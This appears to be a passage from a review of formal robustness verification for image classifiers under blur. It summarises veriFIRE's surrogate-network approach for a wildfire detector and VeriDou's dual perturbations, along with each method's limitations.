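*veriFIRE* (2026) describes the verification of an industrial wildfire detector under blur meant to be more realistic. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for its blur, but the formula includes steps that current verifiers cannot handle. The researchers therefore trained a small network to imitate the formula and placed it in front of the detector, so that the verifier searches over four blur parameters instead of one. The resulting blur is much closer to an actual sensor's than a box blur or a straight streak is. However, the proof applies to the imitation, which the researchers consider close enough to the formula because they judge its error negligible compared with sensor noise.

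*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* introduces VeriDou, which again allows general kernels and also lets each pixel vary independently. In tests on 14,340 verification problems, it found many more errors in networks that earlier methods had rated as highly robust. The earlier proofs can still be correct, because they covered a smaller set of changes, and enlarging that set can only lower worst-case accuracy. Independent changes to each pixel could cover the rounding and noise that the other guarantees leave out. But they also let the adversary make the ordinary small perturbations described in earlier sections, so some of the new errors may have little to do with blur.
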